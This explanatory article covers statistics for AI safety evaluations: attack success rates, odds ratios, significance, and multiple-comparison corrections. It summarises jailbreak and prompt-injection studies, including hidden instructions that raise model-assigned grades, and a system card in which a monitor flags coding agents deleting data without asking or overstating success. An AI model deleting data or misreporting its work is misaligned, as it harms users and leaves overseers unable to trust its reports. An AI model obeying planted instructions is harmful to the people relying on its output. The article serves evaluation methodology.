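# Practical and statistical significance in AI model evaluations: choosing a minimum meaningful odds ratio before the experiment

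## Attack success rates, p-values and odds ratios

A difference between two groups is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large, by a standard fixed in advance. It is practically significant when it is large enough to matter to someone who has to act on it. The distinction comes up whenever developers test how well an AI system resists misuse, because someone has to make a decision based on the resulting counts of successes and failures.

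Suppose a developer has one model in public use and a candidate to replace it. Testers attack both, trying to draw out output that the models should refuse to give, such as instructions for fraud. Some attacks work on each model, and somewhat more work on the candidate. The developer must decide whether to release the candidate anyway.

### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that, according to a judge, made a model do what it should refuse or avoid. The judge can be a person, a written rule or another model. Here the deployed model serves as the comparison, and its attack success rate is the baseline rate. (Researchers also use "baseline" in another sense: Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, mean by it the success rate of harmful requests sent as they are, with no attack technique applied.)

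An attacker may get more than one try. The attempt budget is the number of tries before an attack counts as failed, and the formula that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give for the rate makes its role explicit. With n harmful requests and a budget of K attempts on each,

attack success rate = (requests with at least one success within K attempts) / n

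The rate is therefore a share of requests, not of single responses, and it rises with K even if the model stays the same. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success over K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison on a single model in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 responses per request, while another scored 31% with one response per request.

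The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Guarani, and tried them on three models, for 150 cases in all. Searching the responses for refusal phrases gave 144 successes, but having a language model score how specific and convincing they were gave only 4. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A comparison of two models needs the same judge and the same budget for both, and even then the judged rate may not measure the real risk.

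Suppose that the developer has settled these matters, draws 100 requests at random for each model from one large pool, and allows a single attempt at each. The results fit in a two-by-two table:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a = 20 | b = 80 | 100 |
| Deployed model | c = 10 | d = 90 | 100 |

The totals should count independent units. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, warn that counting treatment attempts when the units are patients makes the results look more precise than they are. Likewise, ten tries at each of 100 requests make 100 units, not 1,000. If both models face the same requests, the results are paired and need a test designed for pairs.

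### P-values, confidence intervals and power

The candidate's attack success rate was 20% and the deployed model's was 10%. Those rates are certain for these 200 attacks, but the developer wants to know how the two models would compare over all attacks of this kind, of which the 200 are only a sample. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial, where doctors care about the patients in the study mainly as evidence about future patients.

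A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that both models have the same underlying success rate. The p-value is the probability of data at least as far from what that hypothesis predicts as the observed data, if the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the other assumptions, which include random sampling and that nobody picked this result for presentation because its p-value was small. A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a limit set in advance, usually 0.05.

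For the table above, the ordinary chi-squared test gives p = 0.048, and another standard test, based on the odds ratio, gives p = 0.052. Both are large-sample approximations, but only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level. If a developer's rule were to hold back a release whenever the difference was significant, the decision would depend on the choice of formula, which has no bearing on how safe the models are.

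A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are equally safe, so a p-value of 0.048 does not mean that there is a 4.8% chance that they are. The p-value also does not measure the size of the difference. Greenland and colleagues construct two experiments, one with a difference of 3 and a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 1, the other with a difference of 12 and a standard error of 4. Both have p = 0.003, though one effect is four times the other. The importance of a difference depends on what a successful attack can do, and the formula does not include that information. A large p-value shows only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be just as compatible with a serious one.

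These mistakes are common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies of how people read such statistics, found that even some people with advanced statistical training believe significance implies a large or meaningful effect. Reports on attacks give readers many chances to make this mistake. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models on 250 prompts each and found significant differences between 14 of the 21 possible pairs at p < 0.05, with no correction for the number of tests. If all seven models were equally vulnerable, about one of the 21 pairs would differ significantly on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 14. But the count does not show how large the difference between any two models is.

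A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated error rate, conventionally 5%, which makes a 95% interval. For the difference between the two rates in the table, the interval runs from 0.2 to 19.8 percentage points, so the candidate might be barely worse than the deployed model, or an extra fifth of all attacks might succeed against it. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true difference if testers repeated the exercise many times and the assumptions held, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

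A single success rate also has a confidence interval. The simplest formula for it is unreliable near 0% or 100%, so *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how random variation affects attack success, uses the Wilson interval. With no successes in 100 attacks, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model is certainly invulnerable, while the Wilson interval extends to 3.7%. The same study counts 1,000 prompts, each run with five random seeds, as 5,000 runs, so its intervals are too narrow if runs of the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes. In the example, the Wilson intervals are 5.5% to 17.4% for the deployed model and 13.3% to 28.9% for the candidate. The difference is significant at the 5% level (chi-squared p = 0.048) even though these intervals overlap. Many readers would conclude from the overlap that it is not significant, which Greenland and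 colleagues list as a fallacy. Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference itself.

Power is the probability, calculated before any data are collected, that a planned experiment's test will reach significance if an effect of a stated size exists. If two models' true attack success rates are 10% and 20%, an experiment with 100 attacks per model has a power of about one half, so a developer would miss this doubling about half the time. Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. Even then, Greenland and colleagues point out, two independent studies of the same real effect will both reach significance only 64% of the time, and only one will 32% of the time. Two laboratories testing the same pair of models could therefore easily seem to contradict each other even if neither made a mistake.

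### Risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio

Statisticians commonly compare two success rates in one of three ways. The names of these measures come from medicine, where "risk" means the probability of an event. In this report, the event is a successful attack.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | a/(a+b) − c/(c+d) | 0.20 − 0.10 = 10 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0 |
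| Odds ratio | (a/b) / (c/d) | 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. On the candidate, 20 attacks succeeded and 80 failed, so the odds of success are 0.25. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.25 means that the odds of success are 2.25 times as high on the candidate. Reading 2.25 to mean that attacks are 2.25 times as likely to succeed confuses the odds ratio with a risk ratio. Higgins and colleagues describe this confusion as quite common in published medical studies. It always exaggerates the effect, by an amount that depends on the baseline rate.

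Unlike the risk ratio, the odds ratio shows the same size of effect whether the developer counts successful attacks or successful defences. Counting defences simply inverts the odds ratio, from 2.25 to 1/2.25, or 0.44. The risk ratio becomes 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, so a doubling of successful attacks looks like an 11% drop in successful defences.

To put an interval around an odds ratio one works with its natural logarithm. An odds ratio cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its estimates spread unevenly around the true value, while those of its logarithm are roughly normal. Bland and Altman (2000), in *The odds ratio*, give the standard error:

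standard error of log(odds ratio) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

In the example, the standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/20 + 1/80 + 1/10 + 1/90) = 0.417. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.811. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.006 and 1.628, and exponentiating these gives a 95% interval of 0.99 to 5.09. The interval just includes 1, which agrees with the p-value of 0.052 calculated from the ratio 0.811/0.417.

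Most of the uncertainty comes from the ten successes against the deployed model, which contribute 1/10 to the formula's sum of 0.174. When attacks rarely succeed, the precision of the comparison depends mostly on the number of successes, and a large number of failed attacks adds little. The formula fails if any cell is zero. The usual remedy, described by Higgins and colleagues, is to add one half to every cell. Five successes in 100 against none in 100 then gives an odds ratio of 11.6, with an interval from 0.6 to 212. Such data can hardly support any conclusion about the size of the odds ratio, even though the estimate is large.

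Evaluators put up with the awkwardness of odds mainly because of logistic regression, the standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. It models the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 for the candidate, 0 for the deployed model) + terms for other factors

Raising e to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio between the two models with the other factors held fixed. Those factors can include the prompt, the category of harm and the attack technique, so that a model does not look weaker just because it happened to receive more of the easy prompts. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of this kind to 52,272 human judgements of attacks on four AI models, with terms for harm category, technique and language and a separate adjustment for each of 363 prompts and 18 raters. Raw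 success rates ranged from 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41.2% for Pixtral Large, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 5.5. The study also reports an odds ratio of 9.61 for that pair, from an analysis whose outcome is a harm rating on a five-point scale. Interpreting an odds ratio therefore requires knowing which outcome it concerns and what the analysis adjusted for.

### From a difference to a decision

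To decide whether to release the candidate, the developer needs to know whether there is a difference, how large it is, and whether it is large enough to change the decision. The p-value bears on the first question, and in the example the evidence is borderline. The best estimate of the size is an odds ratio of 2.25, but the data are compatible with anything from practically no difference to a fivefold increase in the odds. The developer cannot answer the third question from the table, even with more data. In medicine, Higgins and colleagues write, what counts as important depends on the outcome and on the values and preferences of the people concerned.

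The developer has to make that judgement by choosing a minimum meaningful odds ratio, the smallest odds ratio that would change the decision. With a minimum of 1.5, for example, the developer would hold the candidate back if the odds of a successful attack were at least 1.5 times those on the deployed model. The interval from 0.99 to 5.09 includes 1.5, so on these data the candidate may be acceptable or well beyond the limit. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" would have hidden this uncertainty.

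## Why a small difference can be statistically significant

With 100 attacks per model, the developer could not tell a trivial difference from a serious one. The obvious remedy is to run more attacks. Suppose that another developer compares a deployed model and its candidate replacement with 5,000 attacks on each:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 300 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
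| Deployed model | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |

The attack success rates are 6% and 5%. If the two models were equally vulnerable, the best estimate of their common rate would be 550/10,000, or 5.5%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.055 × 0.945 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)) = 0.00456

The observed difference of 0.01 is 2.19 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 2.8% of the time (p = 0.028), so the difference is statistically significant.

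The odds of success are 300/4,700 = 0.0638 on the candidate and 250/4,750 = 0.0526 on the deployed model, which makes the odds ratio 1.21. Its logarithm is 0.193, with a standard error of

√(1/300 + 1/4,700 + 1/250 + 1/4,750) = 0.088

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives 0.020 and 0.366, and exponentiating these gives a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.44.

In the comparison with 100 attacks per model, an odds ratio of 2.25 was borderline significant. Here an odds ratio of 1.21 is clearly significant. A developer who held back every significantly worse candidate would hold this one back, but a developer with a minimum meaningful odds ratio of 1.5 would probably release it, because the whole interval lies below 1.5.

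### The effect of sample size

The p-value depends on how many standard errors the observed difference is from zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so running a hundred times as many attacks makes it ten times smaller but doesn't change the true difference between the models. In the table, the rates remain at 6% and 5% and only the number of attacks changes.

| Attacks per model | Successes (candidate, deployed) | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p |
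|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30, 25 | 1.21 | 0.70 to 2.09 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 300, 250 | 1.21 | 1.02 to 1.44 | 0.028 |
| 50,000 | 3,000, 2,500 | 1.21 | 1.15 to 1.28 | 0.000000000004 |

The difference becomes significant at about 4,000 attacks per model. Any difference, however small, becomes significant with enough attacks. For example, rates of 5.00% and 5.01% would differ significantly after about 37 million attacks on each model.

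*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts at prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. They succeeded in 20.0% of cases against GPT 5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT 5.5. The odds ratio is 1.05, and the post describes the two models as comparable. With about 19,500 independent cases per model, the same difference would be statistically significant.

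*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) analyzed more than 250,000 user messages. With a sample that large, the researchers expected even trivial differences to be statistically significant, so they judged importance by Cliff's delta. This is the probability that a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. They treated effects below 0.15 as negligible, whatever the p-value.

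### The effect-size limit hidden in a p-value

A rule that acts on p < 0.05 also acts on the size of the difference, although nobody has chosen that size. An odds ratio above 1 is significant when its logarithm exceeds 1.96 standard errors, that is, when

odds ratio > exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

where a, b, c and d are the four cells of the table. For a deployed model with an observed rate of 10%, the smallest results that pass are these:

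| Attacks per model | Successes on deployed model | Fewest significant successes on candidate | Candidate's rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 21 | 21.0% | 2.39 |
| 500 | 50 | 71 | 14.2% | 1.49 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 561 | 11.2% | 1.14 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,188 | 10.4% | 1.04 |

(With the chi-squared test, 20 successes in the first row would already be significant.) Someone who says "we hold back any candidate that is significantly worse" is therefore using an odds ratio limit of about 2.4 or about 1.04, depending on the testing budget. The limit also changes with the baseline rate. In the main example, where the baseline is 5%, the limit is 1.19, because 295 successes on the candidate would have given p = 0.048 and 294 would have given p = 0.053.

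This creates a bad incentive. Without doing anything dishonest with the data, a developer can run fewer attacks to make the rule more lenient when it wants to release a candidate, or run more to make almost any improvement significant when it wants to advertise a safer model.

Sample size and the significance threshold also affect which biases researchers find. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for biases in language models' decisions, using between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs in the final stage of each test. The smallest biases it detected, 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, came from experiments with larger samples or a less strict threshold. Biases of 5 to 6 points were significant even under the strict thresholds. A 2-point bias could therefore be detected in one model and missed in another only because the tests differed.

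### Why two models are rarely exactly equal

A candidate with different weights will respond differently to at least some requests. The two success rates would be equal only if the requests on which the candidate is weaker exactly balanced those on which it is stronger. That could happen, but there is no reason to expect it. A significant result would be more useful if many pairs of models were exactly equally vulnerable, because it would then separate those pairs from the unequal ones.

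Statisticians made the general point long ago, and the online anthology *Everything Is Correlated* collects many of their statements. Joseph Berkson argued in 1938 that no real set of measurements follows a normal curve exactly, so a chi-squared test will reject the curve if there are enough observations, say 200,000. He concluded that if the result of the large test is known beforehand, it is "no test at all", and there seems to be no use in running a small one either, since a small sample is worse than a large one. I. J. Good wrote in 1950 that we can know a die is not perfectly symmetrical without throwing it, because no die is. Hodges and Lehmann argued in 1954 that people usually want to reject a hypothesis only if it is false by enough to matter.

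The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out a further consequence in 1967. A physical theory often predicts a particular value, so more precise data test it more strictly. Many psychological theories predict only that two groups differ, so more data make it easier to reject "no difference" and give the theory a weaker test. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, explains that rejecting a hypothesis nobody believed shows mainly that the researcher has collected enough data to fit a bigger model. The claim "the candidate is worse" has the same weakness. Specifying a minimum difference, as in "the candidate's odds are at least 1.5 times as high", makes it a claim that more data can refute.

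Meehl is also associated with the "crud factor", the tendency of almost all human traits to correlate slightly for reasons unrelated to the theory under test. This part of the argument applies less well to AI evaluations. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) limits its criticism to explanatory theories tested on correlational data, where researchers do not assign people to conditions. A developer who draws requests at random for each model does not have that problem.

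However, evaluations have their own sources of small spurious differences. Suppose that both models in the main example have a true success rate of 5%, but the judge mistakes 1% of the candidate's refusals for successes and makes no mistakes on the deployed model. The candidate's measured rate would then be 5.95%, and the 0.95-point difference between the models would be nearly as large as the observed gap. A larger sample would not remove this error, but it would make the resulting difference more statistically significant.

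Exact equality is sometimes a sensible hypothesis, such as when a developer moves an unchanged model to new servers or adds a filter that none of the test requests can trigger. A significant difference is then informative even if it is tiny, because either the change had an effect it should not have had or the measurement is faulty.

### The American Statistical Association's statement

These arguments were already old by 2016, but misuse of p-values was still so widespread that the American Statistical Association issued its first formal statement on a specific matter of statistical practice. Of the six principles in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), the fifth is the most relevant to the main example: any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough.

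The third principle is that scientific conclusions and business or policy decisions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The association acknowledged that people often have to make yes-or-no decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a candidate needs some threshold, but the p-value alone should not determine it. The statement mentions confidence intervals and decision-theoretic modelling among the alternatives but does not explain how to choose an effect size that matters, and it omits statistical power for simplicity.

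### A significant but small effect: hidden instructions in graded papers

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a writer could get a better grade from a language model by hiding instructions in the paper being graded. Their Wharton School report, *This is an Excellent Paper*, distinguishes statistical significance from practical significance.

The study used 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. The models graded each paper on five criteria, worth up to two points each, for a total between 0 and 10. Each paper had one version without hidden instructions and six altered versions. The altered versions contained either a single sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks, placed at the beginning, middle or end. Each model graded every version of every paper ten times. Each model's average for one version therefore came from about 1,440 gradings, although repeated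 gradings of the same paper are not independent. The study included roughly 40,000 trials in total.

The hidden instructions raised scores by an average of about 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, or a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. Wanjura and colleagues call this increase statistically significant but small, and negligible for most practical grading purposes. That seems right for ordinary coursework but less obviously right for a competition in which a quarter of a point separates the winners from the rest, although the p-value is the same for both uses.

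The effect was also much larger in some cases than the small average suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 barely reacted to the instructions, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the longer papers rose by more than 10 points when the instructions came at the beginning or in the middle. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that the average leaves out, gave scores nearly 20 points higher. A university choosing a grader needs the figure for the model and the kind of paper it will use, because it could dismiss a problem that is serious for its own case if it looked only at the pooled result.

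### Many comparisons

Dividing results by model, position and length produces many comparisons, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. A false alarm is a statistically significant difference between models that are actually equal. The probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate. For six independent tests at the 0.05 level, it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

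Comparisons that share models are not independent. To measure the effect of this, Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs, repeating the simulation 2,000 times. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, and it reduced the rate to 4%.

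Two other corrections are common. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any.

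The seven-model comparison in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* shows what these methods change. Recalculating the tests from the published rates gives the following:

| Method | Significant pairs out of 21 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 14 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 13 |
| Holm | 9 |
| Bonferroni | 9 |

Six of the nine pairs that remain significantly different under every correction method involve Mistral-7B, which had a success rate of 62.0%, about twice that of the next most vulnerable model. Those six would remain significant under any reasonable correction. Correction matters for closer pairs, such as Gemma2-9B at 26.0% and Llama-3.1-8B at 18.4%, which differ significantly only without correction for the other 20 tests.

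Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the effect size implicitly required for significance. Without correction, the smallest significant odds ratio among the 21 pairs is 1.56 and the largest non-significant one is 1.41. With Bonferroni correction, those figures become 1.97 and 1.83. The limit rises from about 1.5 to about 1.9 because the researchers tested seven models, but testing more models does not make an odds ratio of 1.6 less dangerous. In the main example, if the developer had run one other test, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.025, and the p-value of 0.028 would no longer be significant.

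*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the sample needed to establish a given difference. It also recommends declaring the set of comparisons before seeing any p-values. For seven models, that set could be all 21 possible pairs or only the six pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and the choice changes the smallest difference the evaluation can establish. In its statement, the American Statistical Association likewise asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored.

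With enough data, even a trivial difference can remain significant after any of these corrections. In *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (2026), a study of software that interprets computer logs, all three comparisons between input lengths remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, although the effects were negligible on the study's own scale. Losing significance after a correction does not show that two models are equal, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about its own results. The five pairs that lose significance under Bonferroni in the seven-model comparison have odds ratios between about 1.6 and 1.8, and some of those differences may well be real and important.

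Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a faulty measurement either. The seven-model study also scored responses with a second judge, a program that counted an attack as successful unless the response was very short or contained a refusal phrase from a fixed list. This gave success rates of 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% for Llama-3-8B. The odds ratio is 3.4, and the difference would remain significant after correction for millions of tests. But the program recognised only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 supposed successes were refusals written with curly ones. The study's main judge, a language model that the researchers had not yet checked against human labels, gave rates of 18.4% and 17.2%, with p = 0.73.

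## What an odds ratio says about the size of a risk

So far the developer has used a minimum meaningful odds ratio of 1.5 without asking how many more attacks would succeed at that ratio. The answer depends on the baseline rate. If 0.1% of attacks succeed against the deployed model, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that 0.15% succeed against the candidate, or one more success in every 2,000 attacks. If half of all attacks succeed against the deployed model, the same odds ratio means that 60% succeed against the candidate, or one more in every ten.

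### Converting between odds ratios and rates

To find the candidate's rate, turn the baseline rate p into odds, multiply by the odds ratio and turn the result back into a rate. In one step,

candidate's rate = (odds ratio × p) / (1 − p + odds ratio × p)

With an odds ratio of 2 and a baseline of 10%, this is 0.20/1.10, or 18.2%. Other baselines give very different increases:

| Baseline rate | Rate at an odds ratio of 2 | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio |
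|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 |

The increase is largest for mid-range baselines, because a rate near 100% can rise only slightly. For an odds ratio R above 1, the increase is at most (√R − 1)/(√R + 1), which is 17.2 percentage points for an odds ratio of 2 and 10.1 points for 1.5.

When the baseline rate is low, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are almost the same. *An Effect Size Primer* (Ferguson, 2009), a guide for psychologists and clinicians, repeats a rule of thumb that the two diverge once the rate in either group exceeds 20%.

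A rise of two percentage points gives an odds ratio of 2.04 from a baseline of 2%, 1.23 from 10% and 1.10 from 30%. A developer with an odds ratio limit of 1.5 would therefore reject the rise from the 2% baseline and accept the other two, although each means 200 more successful attacks in every 10,000.

Intuition does not settle which measure is better, because no single measure agrees with every reasonable judgement about the size of a risk. Ferguson writes that a four-point difference may be insignificant between 76% and 80% but very significant between 1% and 5%. This judgement follows the odds ratio, which is 1.26 in the first case and 5.2 in the second. But the same guide suggests that a doubling of risk might mean little from a base of 1% and more from a base of 10%, which follows the risk difference.

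### Published conventions for small and large odds ratios

Taking the limit from one of several published scales would be convenient. Most of these scales go back to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a difference between two averages small, medium or large if it was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations.

Chen, Cohen and Chen (2010), in *How big is a big odds ratio?*, used the normal curve to translate these labels into odds ratios (this is a different Cohen). Applied to attacks, their method assumes that attack strengths follow a normal curve and that an attack succeeds if its strength passes some threshold. With a baseline success rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average strength. Raising every attack's strength by 0.2 standard deviations increases the success rate to 1.7%, raising it by 0.5 increases the rate to 3.4%, and raising it by 0.8 increases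 the rate to 6.3%. The corresponding odds ratios match the published values of 1.68, 3.47 and 6.71, apart from rounding. For a baseline of 5%, Wuensch (2019), in *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects*, lists lower values from the same source. At 50%, the same calculation gives 1.38, 2.24 and 3.72.

Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, started instead from Cohen's labels for correlations, which call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Two yes-or-no variables can seldom reach a correlation of 1, so Olivier and Bell used 10%, 30% and 50% of the highest correlation that the table's row and column totals allow. With two groups of equal size and a very rare outcome, a share k of that maximum corresponds to an odds ratio of (1 + k)/(1 − k).

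| Convention | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 1% baseline | 1.68 | 3.47 | 6.71 |
| Chen and colleagues, 5% baseline | 1.52 | 2.74 | 4.72 |
| Olivier and Bell | 1.22 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Ferguson | 2.0 (recommended minimum) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

An odds ratio of 2 is thus small, more than medium, or the least that deserves attention, depending on the convention. Ferguson wants researchers to stop converting odds ratios into standard deviations, but Chen and colleagues used that conversion to obtain their values a year later. Ferguson also cautions that the values of 2, 3 and 4 are not tied to the correlation scale that underlies the rest of the guide.

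Even if these scales agreed, a developer could not adopt any of them for attack success rates, because none accounts for consequences. Cohen's labels are based on the size of a difference relative to the ordinary variation within groups. Wuensch recalls a trial in which aspirin explained 0.12% of the variation in who had a heart attack, a trivial effect by those labels. The researchers thought it unethical to continue and told everyone on the placebo to start taking aspirin.

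Ferguson's minimum of 2.0 is a guideline for social science, where weak effects on poorly validated measures often fail to hold up. Ferguson allows that lower values may matter for outcomes such as death in rigorous trials. One of the guide's examples is a trial of circumcision against HIV in Kenya. In that trial, 47 of 1,393 uncircumcised men became infected, compared with 22 of 1,391 circumcised men. The odds ratio is 2.2, just above the minimum, yet the researchers stopped the trial to offer the operation to everyone. A successful attack that yields usable instructions for a weapon is more like an infection than a questionnaire score, so odds ratios below 2.0 may matter in AI evaluations too.

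Software can hide how the size label for an odds ratio depends on the baseline. Quantargo's *interpret oddsratio* documents an R function that by default labels every odds ratio using the cut-offs for a 1% baseline. It would label an increase in attack success from 50% to 61% "very small", because the odds ratio is under 1.68. Applying the method that produced those cut-offs to a 50% baseline puts the increase between small and medium.

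Olivier and Bell themselves advise against such conventions when researchers know what difference matters in practice. A developer can work out that difference from the losses a successful attack would cause.

### A rare event: severe misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra

When an event is rare, a large odds ratio can correspond to a tiny risk difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had each model produce the next turn of conversations from 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Odds ratios and risk differences are calculated the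 same way for attacks, although nobody was attacking the models in this test.

| | Flagged at severity 3 or above | Not flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 54,145 | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 54,184 | 0.063% |

The odds of a severe flag were 2.1 times as high on Sol (95% interval 1.4 to 3.2). The risk difference was 7 per 10,000 tasks (interval 3.5 to 10.9). These intervals were calculated as if the runs were independent, although both models worked on the same tasks. If both models were flagged on some of the same tasks, a paired analysis would give a narrower interval for the risk difference.

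The risk difference is the number to use for estimating how much harm a change prevents. Here it implies one fewer severe flag for every 1,390 tasks, or about 720 fewer per million. But that figure is specific to this kind of work. OpenAI cautions that its internal tasks differ from what outside users do, so the simulation does not directly measure safety in public use.

The odds ratio may carry over better. If outside users' tasks produced severe misbehaviour a tenth as often on both models, the risk difference would fall to 0.7 per 10,000, but the odds ratio would stay at 2.1. Carrying it over assumes that changing the model has the same proportional effect on different kinds of task. That isn't guaranteed, but it is more plausible than a constant difference in percentage points when the baselines are so far apart.

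Neither the odds ratio nor the risk difference measures how bad each event is. The monitor flagged 19.46% of Sol's tasks and 13.62% of Astra's at severity 1 or 2, which typically means something like overstating success. For these milder flags, the odds ratio is only 1.5, but the risk difference is 584 per 10,000, about 80 times that for severe flags. A developer ranking the two improvements would put the severe flags first by odds ratio but the mild flags first by risk difference.

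OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, gives only the relative result, that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for higher-severity misbehaviour in more than 54,000 tasks. This is accurate, but it would also be accurate if the rate had fallen from 20% to 10%. A reader deciding whether to give the model access to important files would want to know the actual rates.

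### The effect of the attempt budget

An attacker who can keep trying changes the baseline, and with it the odds ratio. Suppose that each try succeeds with a probability of 1% against the deployed model and 1.5% against the candidate, independently of the other tries. The chance of at least one success then grows as follows:

| Tries | Deployed model | Candidate | Risk difference (points) | Odds ratio |
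|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 14.0% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 77.9% | 14.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.99997% | 0.004 | 158 |

Every row compares the same two models. At 1,000 tries, the odds ratio of 158 reflects how often attackers fail, which is 43 times in a million against the deployed model and 0.27 times in a million against the candidate. Attackers almost always get through both models by then, so the difference has no practical importance. The risk difference peaks at 14.9 percentage points at 81 tries and then shrinks toward zero.

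A minimum meaningful odds ratio therefore applies only to a specific number of tries. With a limit of 1.5, this candidate's odds ratio is borderline at one try and far above the limit at 1,000. This is another reason to distrust the published scales, since an evaluator could move a comparison from "small" to "large" just by allowing more tries.

If every try is independent and equally likely to succeed, the logarithm of the candidate's failure rate divided by the logarithm of the deployed model's failure rate stays constant, at 1.50 here, for any number of tries.

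OpenAI reports results of this kind from Gray Swan, a company that tests models by attacking them. Gray Swan estimated that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, an odds ratio of 4.0. Under the table's assumptions, the odds ratio for a single attempt would be 3.6.

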